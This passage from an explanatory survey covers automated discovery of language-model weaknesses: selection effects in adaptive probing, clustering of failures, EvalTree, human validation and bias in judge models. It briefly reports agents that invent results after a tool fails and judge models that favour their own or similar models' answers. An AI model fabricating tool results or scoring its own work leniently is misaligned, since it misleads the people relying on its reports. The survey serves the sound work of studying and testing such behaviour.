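and the chance of seeing it in at least two of three sibling tasks is then about 73%, if the attempts are independent. A mistake that occurs in only 10% of attempts would still earn the label 18% of the time. "Agent behaviour" therefore means that the mistake can recur, and the agent may well avoid it on most attempts. Even so, a recurrence in a new task is much better evidence than a plausible explanation of one failure.

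Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that manages an agent's context and decides when it stops. They used 347 generated environments and found 1,244 failures, counting each mistake within a run separately. Some agents planned a necessary action but never carried it out. Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max sometimes kept researching until the run ended, without creating the file they had to deliver. A question-and-answer test would miss these mistakes, since the agent may know what to do.

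*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a more controlled way to find the cause of a failure. It runs an agent with its real tools, then changes one tool's response and keeps the others the same. If the agent invents a result after a search tool times out, the tester can attribute the invented result to the timeout. This gives clearer evidence of cause than a sibling task, in which many details change together, but someone has to choose which faults to test.

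Failures of this kind also show why ProbeLLM uses only questions with checkable answers. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two judge models classified how agents behaved after a tool failed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is complete agreement), was only 0.58. It was 0.91 when the judges compared the agents' answers from the same runs with known correct answers. An adaptive search uses each verdict to choose its next test, so unreliable verdicts can misdirect the search as well as distort its results.

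### The selection effect

Llama 3.1 8B failed 80% of ProbeLLM's questions on average. ProbeLLM chose questions that the model was likely to fail, and an error rate on such a set mostly reflects how good the search is at finding failures. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model gives wrong answers to its users' questions.

Suppose two travel assistants answer the same mix of questions, with these error rates:

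| Topic | Share of ordinary use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary journeys | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Clock changes | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Currency conversion | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| **All questions** | 100% | **5.9%** | **11.5%** |

In ordinary use, A makes about half as many errors as B. An adaptive search on A would soon concentrate on clock changes and find an error rate near 80%. A search on B would concentrate on currency conversion and find a rate of about 40%. A tester who compared these figures would conclude that A is twice as bad as B.

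Giving both models the same tailored questions doesn't solve the problem. A fails 80% of the clock-change questions and B fails 10%, while on the currency questions A fails 2% and B fails 40%. Each model looks worse on the set written for it. Combining the two sets in equal parts gives failure rates of 41% for A and 25% for B. This still ranks the models in the wrong order, because neither set contains the ordinary journeys that make up most use.

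ProbeLLM's own results show that such comparisons can depend on which model writes the questions. Huang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with other probing models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20% and GPT-5.2 failed 43%. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, Gemini failed 71% and GPT-5.2 failed 54%. The order of these two models reversed, although Huang and colleagues describe the relative trends across target models as consistent.

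Another odd result is that Llama, the weaker probing model, usually obtained the higher error rates. GPT-5.2 failed 46% of Llama's questions on average and 32% of Claude's. This may be because Llama wrote more wrong answer keys. Large differences between target models are more trustworthy. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 75% of the questions and GPT-5.2 failed 29%.

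Selecting questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose a probing model writes 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and the target model fails 95 (10%) of the other 950. The target model will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, so about a third of the recorded failures will be false, although only 5% of the questions were faulty. A search that then writes more questions like the recorded failures will produce more questions with the same fault.

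Chance has a similar effect. If a system keeps only the questions that the target model fails, as task elicitation does, the model's recorded error rate on that set is 100% by construction. Some of those failures will disappear on a second attempt. Writing new questions on the same topic, as AutoBencher does for the topic it selects, gives a more accurate error rate for that topic, but the search still picked the topic because of its results.

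To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, a tester has to weight each topic by how often it comes up:

$$\text{error rate in use} = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the error rate on topic $k$ and $w_k$ is that topic's share of ordinary use. For model A, this gives the 5.9% in the table. Adaptive search can help find topics with a high $e_k$, and fresh questions can measure $e_k$, but the weights $w_k$ have to come from records of what people ask.

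*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes another way to compare abilities, which is to rate every question on a shared scale of difficulty. A model with an ability of 3 on some dimension should succeed about half the time on questions with a difficulty of 3 on that dimension and no higher difficulty on any other. Two models' scores could then be compared even if the models had answered different questions. However, this only works if the ratings match how difficult the questions are for the models. The question about the March clock change needs simple addition and one well-known fact, so it would probably get a low rating. A model that kept failing it would then appear to have little ability on the dimensions involved, even if it could solve much harder problems of other kinds.

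## Turning thousands of generated tasks into a readable summary

A discovery run produces far more results than anyone will read. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o explore itself, they ended up with 1,330 task families. They gave survey participants up to two minutes per task, and at that pace reviewing the whole archive would take about 44 hours. A safety reviewer with one afternoon needs someone to group the results, name the groups and rank them. Summarizing the results this way can introduce errors even if every task is valid and every score is right.

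### From archive to Capability Report

Lu and colleagues automate most of the work. They start with six lines of text about each task family: its name, its description, the capability it measures, its estimated difficulty, an example instruction and whether the target model succeeded. Software turns this text into an embedding.

An embedding has too many dimensions to draw, so a program called t-SNE places the families on a flat map, keeping each one as close as possible to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. A second program, HDBSCAN, then groups families that are crowded together on the map. It determines the number of groups, but the user sets the minimum group size, which was 16 families in these experiments. GPT-4o reads the names and descriptions of the families in each group and writes a label of up to ten words, such as "Poetry Generation, Interpretation, and Analysis".

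The probing model uses these groups to write a Capability Report. It first picks up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures from each group. It then analyses each group using those examples and the group's success rates. Finally, it writes an overview based on all the group analyses and the overall statistics.

Each stage passes on less of the evidence, so a few striking examples can outweigh the success rates and make the summary misleading. In the overview of its own abilities, GPT-4o listed strategic planning as a difficulty, although it had solved 92% of the task families in the group with that label. It listed basic mathematical proofs among its surprising failures, although it had solved 19 of the 21 families about proofs. It also described its spatial reasoning as strong because of some origami instructions, although spatial tasks were among its weakest.

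Choosing the surprising examples was the hardest part to automate. Lu and colleagues first asked people to mark the results that surprised them, but the people marked about 37% of the tasks, too many to be useful. A model used to predict what people would find surprising flagged trivial successes and missed some of the interesting failures. Lu and colleagues therefore picked the examples in their paper by hand, and searched the web for each one to check that the target model had not memorised it.

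The paper presents one success as a variant of Einstein's riddle, but the printed version matches the classic zebra puzzle clue for clue, and GPT-4o had very probably seen that puzzle in training.

### What the map can hide

The map of task families is made with t-SNE, which mainly preserves close neighbours, so distances between groups can be misleading. If poetry appears next to law and far from songwriting, this doesn't show that poetry tasks have more in common with law than with songwriting.

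The settings also affect the result. The t-SNE setting perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours each point is kept close to, and changing it can split a group or merge two. The minimum group size matters even more to a safety reviewer, because a high minimum can hide a narrow failure mode. If the archive contained ten families about clock changes, they could not form their own group under a minimum of 16 and would be absorbed into a larger one.

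HDBSCAN normally leaves some points out of every group and labels them noise. The 25 published groups contain all 1,330 families, so either there was no noise or the leftovers became a group. The second seems more likely, because the largest group has 185 families and the broad label "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning". It is also missing from the table of contents of the published Capability Report, which lists 23 groups. The largest groups in the other two archives have similarly broad labels. Families that fit no group are hard to summarise, but they may include the most novel tasks in the archive.

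A more basic problem is that these groups mostly reflect topics. The embedded text includes whether the target model failed, but not why. Suppose a model fails to account for the clock change when calculating the arrival of a night train, the pay for a night shift and the time of a patient's next dose. These tasks would probably end up in groups about travel, wages and medicine, each with one odd failure, and nobody would see the pattern. Two failures on train tasks might also share a group even though one came from the clock change and the other from a misread timetable.

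A group's average success rate can hide differences within the group. Suppose a travel group contains ten task families about daytime journeys and ten about journeys through a clock change, and a model solves all of the first ten and none of the second. Its success rate is 50%, the same as that of a model that gets each kind of journey right half the time. A travel company could safely use the first model for daytime journeys, but it couldn't tell this from the average.

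### Grouping failures by what went wrong

ProbeLLM, the tree search for weaknesses, groups failures by their causes as well as their topics. After the search, GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error. Huang and colleagues add this description to the question before calculating the embedding:

$$z(x) = \text{emb}(x \,\Vert\, \text{error}(x))$$

Here $x$ is the question, and the double bar means that one text follows the other. The questions about the train, the night shift and the patient's dose would all include a phrase such as "ignored the change to summer time", which brings them closer together. HDBSCAN then groups the failures.

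To name a group of failures, a language model needs examples of where the failure stops as well as what it looks like. Given only a few failures about night trains, it might write that the target model "struggles with timetables", which is too broad. Huang and colleagues therefore give it a few typical failures from the centre of the group and several from the edge. They pair each edge failure with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly.

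For example, the model may fail on a task about a train that leaves at 22:50 and arrives after the clocks go forward, but succeed when the train leaves at the same time and arrives at 00:50, before the change. This suggests that the model can read a timetable and add hours, and fails only when the journey crosses the clock change.

Huang and colleagues compared the groups they got from ProbeLLM's failures with those from failures on existing benchmarks:

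| Target model | Benchmark groups | Average size | ProbeLLM groups | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

Smaller groups are easier to describe precisely. But ProbeLLM's Micro search generates close variants of the same question, which would form tight groups whatever the target model's weaknesses were. The search therefore partly explains the higher counts, and they don't show how much the error descriptions helped.

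Many failures also ended up in no group. The share left ungrouped ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 37%, compared with 61% for the failures AutoDetect found. A reader who sees only the named groups misses about a third to a half of the failures. Some of these may be flukes, but others may belong to a failure mode that the search didn't follow up.

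Huang and colleagues varied the HDBSCAN settings to check how stable the groups were. They took every pair of failures that shared a group under at least one combination of settings and measured how often the two stayed together under the other combinations. The average ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the target model. Huang and colleagues describe the groups as robust, but at 0.55, pairs are separated, on average, under nearly half of the other combinations.

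In a human check, five annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The failures within each group clearly have something in common, but the result is weaker evidence that they share a single cause, because annotators could often spot the odd one out by its subject. The annotators also rated the written descriptions of the groups between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. They judged each description against failures from the same group, so the ratings don't test whether the descriptions hold for new questions.

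### A tree of skills

A list of groups has only one level of detail, which may be too broad for some weaknesses and too narrow for others. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead arranges the questions in a hierarchy. It applies this method to existing benchmarks, but the method needs only questions and results, so it could also organise a generated archive.

A language model first describes the skill each question requires, leaving out the question's specific content. Software embeds these descriptions and divides them into smaller and smaller groups until every branch ends in a single question. At each split, it tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that best separates the descriptions. The language model then names the branches from the bottom up, summarising the skills below each one.

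The next step is to find the weak branches. The user chooses an accuracy threshold $\tau$, and a binomial test checks whether the target model's accuracy on a branch is significantly below it. If the model answers $k$ of $n$ questions correctly, the test calculates the chance of a result this low or lower for a model whose true accuracy is $\tau$:

$$P(X \leq k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\tau^i(1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

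Suppose $\tau$ is 80%, and a branch about arrival times has 60 questions, of which the model answers 40 correctly. A model with 80% accuracy would score this low only about 1% of the time, so the branch counts as weak. The method also tests the two branches directly below it. The model answers 37 of 40 questions about ordinary journeys correctly, but only 3 of 20 about journeys through a clock change. Because the ordinary-journey branch is not weak, "arrival times" would be a misleading name for the problem, and the method reports only the clock-change branch.

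Zeng and colleagues report a case where an overall score hides a difference between skills. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on questions about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on questions about geometric relationships that involve trigonometry.

The tree can still miss a weakness if the skill descriptions don't capture it. A language model might describe both kinds of journey as "adding a duration to a time of day", which would mix them together. The language model writes these descriptions without seeing the target model's mistakes, whereas ProbeLLM's embeddings include them. Testing many branches also produces some false alarms by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this, and leave the user to allow for it when choosing the threshold.

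The EvalTree paper compares its method with two earlier ones, TextDiff and QualEval. One test used made-up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. For most list lengths, EvalTree recovered the known weaknesses better than either earlier method did at its best. Finding 20 weaknesses on the MATH benchmark cost about 20 times as much in language-model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and 8 times as much with QualEval.

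EvalTree also reports generating training data aimed at the weaknesses it found. On MATH, the resulting accuracy gain for Llama 3.1 8B was 2.5 times the gain from the same amount of general mathematics data. The experiment shows that the descriptions of weaknesses were specific enough to guide the creation of useful training data.

A model can also look weak on a branch because the scoring is bad. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and inclusive communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

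### Scales fixed in advance

Each new archive produces its own groups, and the labels from the three runs by Lu and colleagues mostly differ, so a reviewer can't easily compare the summaries.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fixing the categories first. It uses 18 rubrics to rate what a task demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. In a later application, *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on these scales. Combining the ratings with a model's results on rated questions gives a profile of its abilities and a prediction of its performance on any new question rated the same way. Zhou and colleagues report better predictions than those from embeddings or a fine-tuned model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

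*Nature* published the study in 2026. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team chose a moderate set of basic abilities in advance instead of trying to discover them all from the results. This approach assumes that all cognitive tasks draw on the same few abilities. A narrow fault such as the clock change fits poorly with both that assumption and a shared scale of difficulty.

This mismatch could be useful in automated discovery, though. If the profile gives a model a 95% chance of solving a task and the model fails it repeatedly, a tester can calculate how surprising that result is. The tester could then rank the whole archive by this measure instead of asking people or models what surprises them. Faulty tasks would also rank near the top, so someone would still have to check the first few dozen.

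### Testing a summary on fresh tasks

A summary is useful if it helps a reader predict what the target model will do next. To test this, someone can give readers the summary, show them new questions and ask for the probability that the model will answer each one correctly. The Brier score then measures how far off they were:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability the reader gives that the model will answer question $i$ correctly, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

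Suppose there are 20 new questions, and the model answers all ten about daytime journeys correctly and all ten about clock changes wrongly. Three readers have different summaries:

| What the reader knows | Prediction for daytime journeys | Prediction for clock changes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| The model is weak at timetables | 20% | 20% | 0.34 |
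| The model fails when the clocks change | 90% | 10% | 0.01 |

The second reader does worse than the first, so an overly broad description can be less useful than a plain average. This would be hard to notice if the test included only clock changes, where the second reader scores 0.04. The new questions therefore have to include some just outside the described weakness. They should also come from a different author or model, because the original loop may keep producing the same kind of question.

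EvalTree comes closest to passing such a test. Zeng and colleagues set aside part of each benchmark, and a language model picked out the held-out questions that matched each written weakness. The target models did worse on the questions matching EvalTree's descriptions than on those matching other methods' descriptions. The language model stood in for a human reader, though the held-out questions came from the same benchmark as the rest.

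In a harder version, Zeng and colleagues built the tree from MATH and tested it on a different benchmark, CollegeMath. The target models' accuracy on questions in weak branches generally stayed below the threshold. But software sorted the questions by their embeddings, so the result is stronger evidence for the groups than for their written descriptions.

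## Checks against human judgement: are the tasks valid and the scores right?

Any summary of a discovery run assumes that the individual results are right. A result can go wrong in three ways, which the night train task illustrates:

- The task can be ill-posed. If the instructions name no country, nobody can tell when the clocks change, and there is no single right answer.
- The answer key can be wrong. The instructions might specify Germany, but the program might hold 02:25 when the right answer is 03:25.
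- The verdict can be wrong. The key is correct, but the scoring code rejects "3:25" because it expects "03:25", or a judge model accepts a wrong time.

A reviewer can spot an ill-posed task by reading the instructions, but has to solve the task to find a wrong answer key and read the target model's response to find a wrong verdict.

### The survey of GPT-4o's tasks

Lu and colleagues hired people through CloudResearch, an online survey platform, to check tasks from GPT-4o's exploration of itself. They looked for participants who had used models such as ChatGPT. For each task, a participant saw the description, the instructions and GPT-4o's answer. The participant judged whether the instructions made sense and matched the description, how difficult the task was, whether GPT-4o had succeeded and whether the result was surprising.

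Participants earned 25 cents per task, and their average pay of $15.79 an hour implies they spent about 57 seconds on each. The whole survey cost $329.25 including fees, which would pay for at most 1,317 ratings, so it can't have covered all 1,330 task families.

The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. This is good evidence that GPT-4o rarely wrote nonsense, but not that the answer keys were right, because participants didn't see them. Someone could also accept the train task in under a minute without noticing the missing country. If the other 7.8% were typical of the whole archive, about 104 families would be invalid. GPT-4o failed only about 143 families, so a tester needs to know how many of those failures came from invalid tasks.

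To compare the automated scores with the participants' verdicts, Lu and colleagues used the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, the share of automated passes that people also accepted, and $R$ is recall, the share of human-accepted answers that the automated scoring also passed. The result was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. False passes outnumbered false failures.

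An F1 of 0.86 can hide poor detection of failures, because the formula ignores the cases in which both sides agree that an answer is wrong. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 answers, and the scores compare as follows:

| | Automated pass | Automated failure |
|---|---|---|
| People accept the answer | 70 | 10 |
| People reject the answer | 13 | 7 |

In this invented example, precision is 70/83, recall is 70/80 and F1 is 0.86, even though the automated scoring missed 13 of the 20 real failures. Passing every answer would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.89. Successes probably outnumbered failures in the survey too, since GPT-4o solved 89% of the families in its archive according to the automated scores. A tester looking for failures should check what share of them the scoring catches.

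Agreement was reasonably high on tasks that participants rated from very easy to difficult, but dropped on those they rated very difficult. Some of these disagreements may be the participants' mistakes, since a minute is not long enough to check a page of advanced mathematics. The survey is therefore least informative about the hardest tasks.

Lu and colleagues also published two cases in which the judge model wrongly failed GPT-4o. In one, GPT-4o had correctly solved the equation $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$, giving 1 and −2.5. In the other, it had given the right volume for a cone with its top cut off, but the instructions had also asked for all the steps. The judge probably never saw these steps, because the system passes on only the text after the word "Answer". Lu and colleagues attribute such errors to the way their software extracts responses.

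### Some of the highlighted results are doubtful

Lu and colleagues highlight one of GPT-4o's successes as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task was to describe a solid object from three views. The front view is a square 4 units on each side with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7. The side view has a total height of 5, including the triangle, so no object fits both views.

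GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex, with a total height of 5. It didn't point out the contradiction. A plain pyramid would also look like a triangle from the front, with no square under it. GPT-4o didn't describe a block under the pyramid. A block 2 units high would make the total height 5 from every side, but the front view would still have no square. The task is ill-posed and the answer is poor, yet the archive records a success.

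A highlighted failure has the opposite problem. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer began with "Dog". Capitalising the words turns "dog" into "Dog", so a literal find-and-replace, such as Python's standard function for replacing text, would leave it unchanged. Most people would probably expect "Cat", but the instructions allow either reading, and GPT-4o's answer is correct under the literal one.

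Some examples from Claude Sonnet 3.5's exploration pair instructions with an answer that doesn't match them. GPT-4o had to make a cipher out of ten colour words and apparently used ten animals, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow instructions. But two of the successes in the same appendix are also mismatched. A question about Lojban, a constructed language, has an answer about Ithkuil, a different one, and a question about a species called the Resonants has an answer about the Chromavores.

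Each family contains two tasks, so the most likely explanation is that the paper prints one task's instructions with the other task's answer. In that case, GPT-4o may have followed its real instructions, which would have listed animals. Its animal cipher encodes the test phrase correctly.

Other highlighted failures are real. For example, the Llama model rotated a three-by-three grid incorrectly. A handful of examples can't give an error rate for the archive, but Lu and colleagues had picked these by hand, so choosing results because they are interesting doesn't replace solving the task to check the score.

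### Bloom's judge and human labels

Conversations are harder to score than arithmetic because people can reasonably disagree about how strongly a model showed a behaviour. To test Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score the same transcripts. They compared each model's scores with their own using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

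Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. These two models may have done best partly because Gupta and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by studying their mistakes. But the team finished the instructions before labelling the transcripts, so they are less likely to have tuned the judge to match those labels.

With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, too few to show whether the judge is reliable on that behaviour. Someone who wants to measure sycophancy would have to label a separate set of sycophancy transcripts.

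A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. If a judge scored every transcript two points above the human label, the correlation would still be 1, but transcripts that people scored 5 or 6 would reach the cut-off of 7 and count towards the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most often in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements involved technical transcripts or borderline behaviour, and had no common pattern.

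Judges also differ in consistency. When each judge scored the same transcripts five times, the Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly on self-preservation and on whether a model's stated reasoning was faithful. Averaging repeated scores would help with GPT-5, but it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

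The conversations themselves vary too. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that those with middling average scores varied most from run to run. A single transcript with a score near the cut-off is therefore weak evidence, even if the judge scored it correctly.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

When GPT-4o explored itself, it also judged its own open-ended answers. Many researchers have found that judge models favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. This bias is difficult to measure because a good model's answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting an independent estimate of the answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer.

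Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this correction still leaves out an important explanation. A model that gets a question wrong probably doesn't know the answer, so it may also choose badly when judging two answers to that question. It would then often vote for its own wrong answer, even without any bias toward its own answers.

They therefore added a control. On questions that the judge had got wrong, they measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, and then how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same better one. If $s_J(a, r)$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $a$ to the reference answer $r$, the self-preference on a question is

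$$\Delta = s_J(\text{own wrong answer}, r) - s_J(\text{another model's wrong answer}, r)$$

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. The control left only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. In about half of the experiments, the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

Some of the bias remained. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more than the control predicts. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models. But GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior news summaries to its own inferior ones.

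For someone checking an archive, this rebuttal mainly affects how to fix the problem. The judge passes wrong answers whether it favours its own style or can't detect the errors. But if the main cause is that it can't detect them, replacing it with another model that can't solve the task either will help very little.

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text that a larger model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges also favour their own students, that the bias is stronger for smaller students, and that it is particularly hard to detect on subjective questions. A tester who avoids using the target model as its own judge could still get biased scores if the target's training data included the judge's output.

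### Different models make the same mistakes

Models from different families may still share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

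An invented example shows how this distorts a judge's scores. A judge with no answer key marks a target model's answers to 100 questions by comparing them with its own. The judge gets 80 right and the target gets 60. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge wrongly fails the target on the 5 questions that only the target got right. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, they would agree on 5 of the 15 questions both got wrong, and the judge would pass 55 + 5 = 60 answers, which happens to be the correct total. If they agree on 60% of the 15, the judge passes 55 + 9 = 64.

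Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used real models' answers as the key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that err as they do. They measured similarity by

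$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. For example, two independent models with 80% accuracy on questions with four options would agree about 65% of the time. If two such models agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.28.

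In the study, 39 models answered 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. The multiple-choice version showed how accurate and how similar the models were. For the open version, nine judge models marked the answers without seeing the correct ones. After controlling for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple choice.

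Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even among models from different developers. Kim and colleagues independently found the same trend. Stronger judges should make fewer mistakes, but if the trend has continued, a second judge will be less likely to catch the ones that remain. Both studies show correlations, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what causes the bias. Both also rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect could differ in long conversations.

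*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training made almost no difference. At that correlation, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The paper contrasts the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research and some questions have outcomes that would surprise anybody.

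### When real surprises are rare

A fairly accurate judge can still produce mostly false discoveries if real ones are rare. Suppose a loop generates 10,000 tasks, and 1% of them show a real surprise, such as an unexpected failure. The judge flags 90% of the real surprises and wrongly flags 5% of the other tasks.

| | Tasks | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real surprise | 100 | 90 | 10 |
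| No surprise | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 reports are real, or about 15%. In general, if a share $b$ of tasks show a real surprise, and the judge flags a share $h$ of these and a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of reports that are real is

$$\frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more real surprises. A judge that caught all 100 surprises would raise the proportion only to 17%, while one that cut its false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. This problem is easy to miss from overall accuracy, since the judge in the table is right on almost 95% of the tasks.

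A second judge with the same error rates could check the 585 reports. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would keep 81 real surprises and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the remaining reports would be real. But if it repeated 60% of the first judge's false alarms, 297 false reports would remain, and only 21% of the remaining reports would be real. How much a second judge helps therefore depends mostly on how much its errors overlap with the first judge's.

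### Reducing false discoveries

Code can replace the judge wherever a task has a definite answer. Both wrong verdicts that Lu and colleagues published involved numbers that a short program could have checked. A tester can also run the scoring code on a few wrong answers and on several correct answers in different formats, which would catch the problem with "3:25". These steps make the verdict more reliable but don't correct a wrong answer key, so the key still has to come from a calculation or a trusted source, as it does in AutoBencher.

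Using a judge from a different developer than the target model, as is often recommended, reduces the overlap in their errors only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the rate of shared wrong answers was higher for models from the same developer by about 7 points on one leaderboard and 2 points on the other, after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics. Most of the overlap remained when the models came from different developers. They recommend checking each combination of judge and target model against known correct answers, which also shows the direction of the bias.

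Human review is practical if people look only at the flagged tasks. At two minutes each, the 585 reports in the example would take 19.5 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 tasks. Reviewers should solve a task before reading the judge's explanation, since they can be persuaded of a wrong verdict if the explanation is fluent. This review won't find the 10 surprises that the judge missed, and a random sample of 300 unflagged tasks would probably contain none of them.

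Fresh samples guard against chance results. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use them in a method for finding what changes when developers modify a model. They give the original and modified models the same prompts and divide the prompts into two sets. A language model reads 20 pairs of responses to prompts in the first set and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

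A second model then tests the hypothesis on responses from the other set. It receives one prompt and one response at a time, without the name of the model that wrote the response, and scores how well the response fits the description of each model. If the hypothesis is useful, the scores for the two models will differ by more than chance would explain. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the hypothesis were useless.

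With many hypotheses, some will have low p-values by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to a chosen level $q$, in their case 5%. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first $k$ hypotheses. Suppose five hypotheses have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three. It rejects the fourth, which would have passed the usual cut-off of 0.05 for a single test.

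Pope and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of modification, using 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. After a Llama model had trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, an average of 108 of the 135 hypotheses passed. After ten edits to individual facts in another Llama model, an average of 41 passed, although the number varied considerably between runs. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

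In the last case, a language model still wrote 135 descriptions of differences between the original model and the one that forgot Harry Potter. Without the test, a reader could not have known that none of them helped tell the two apart. The method can also find real changes that nobody was looking for. On a different set of prompts, the model with ten edited facts often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union, and one of the edits had concerned the capital of Albania. Each hypothesis cost about 9 cents to write and test.

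A hypothesis can pass even if some of its details are wrong, because it may describe five differences when only one helped the second model tell the responses apart. The results also depend on the prompts. The model that forgot Harry Potter showed no differences on questions about values, but 10 of 50 hypotheses passed on prompts that asked it to complete factual text. Pope and colleagues note that their method examines typical responses, so it can miss rare failures.

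A similar correction for the task archive would require more attempts per task. Under the hypothesis that a model solves a task half the time, five failures in a row give a p-value of 1/32 (about 0.031). For all 143 of GPT-4o's failed families to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg test together, each would need a p-value of at most $143 \times 0.05 / 1330 \approx 0.0054$. That requires eight failures in a row, and those attempts can't be ones used to select the task.

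These statistics protect only against false discoveries caused by chance. If the answer key for the March train is wrong, a model that gives the right time will fail all eight attempts, and the p-value will make the failure look like a real finding.

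## Tests with planted behaviours: does the probing model find what is known to be there?
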